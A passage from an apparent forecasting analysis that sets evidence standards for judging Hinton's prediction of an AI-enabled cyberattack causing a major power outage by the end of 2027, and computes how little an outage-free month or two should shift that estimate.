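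Evidence of AI's role should come from a government investigation, or from a victim or AI company that publishes enough detail for others to check. The attackers' own claim to have used AI isn't enough. Investigators needed more than three months to explain one of the Polish attacks, so the final verdict on an outage in December 2027 should wait until the end of 2028.

The theft from Binance and the attack on the European Commission happened in October 2026, before the interview, and neither was the kind of event Hinton forecast. The Israeli blackouts of 27 November, whose cause was unconfirmed, were within the forecast period. But Israel has only about 10 million people, so the blackouts would fall just short of the forecast even if AI were proven to have caused them.

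A month or two without an outage should hardly change anyone's estimate. At 0.59 outages a year, the rate needed for a 50% chance of one by the end of 2027, the chance of getting through any one month without an outage would be 95%, compared with 99% at 0.1 a year. The chance of having had none by the end of June 2027 would be 67% at the higher rate and 94% at the lower. If none has happened by the end of December 2027, Hinton's unqualified prediction will have been wrong, but an estimate of 50% could still have been reasonable.
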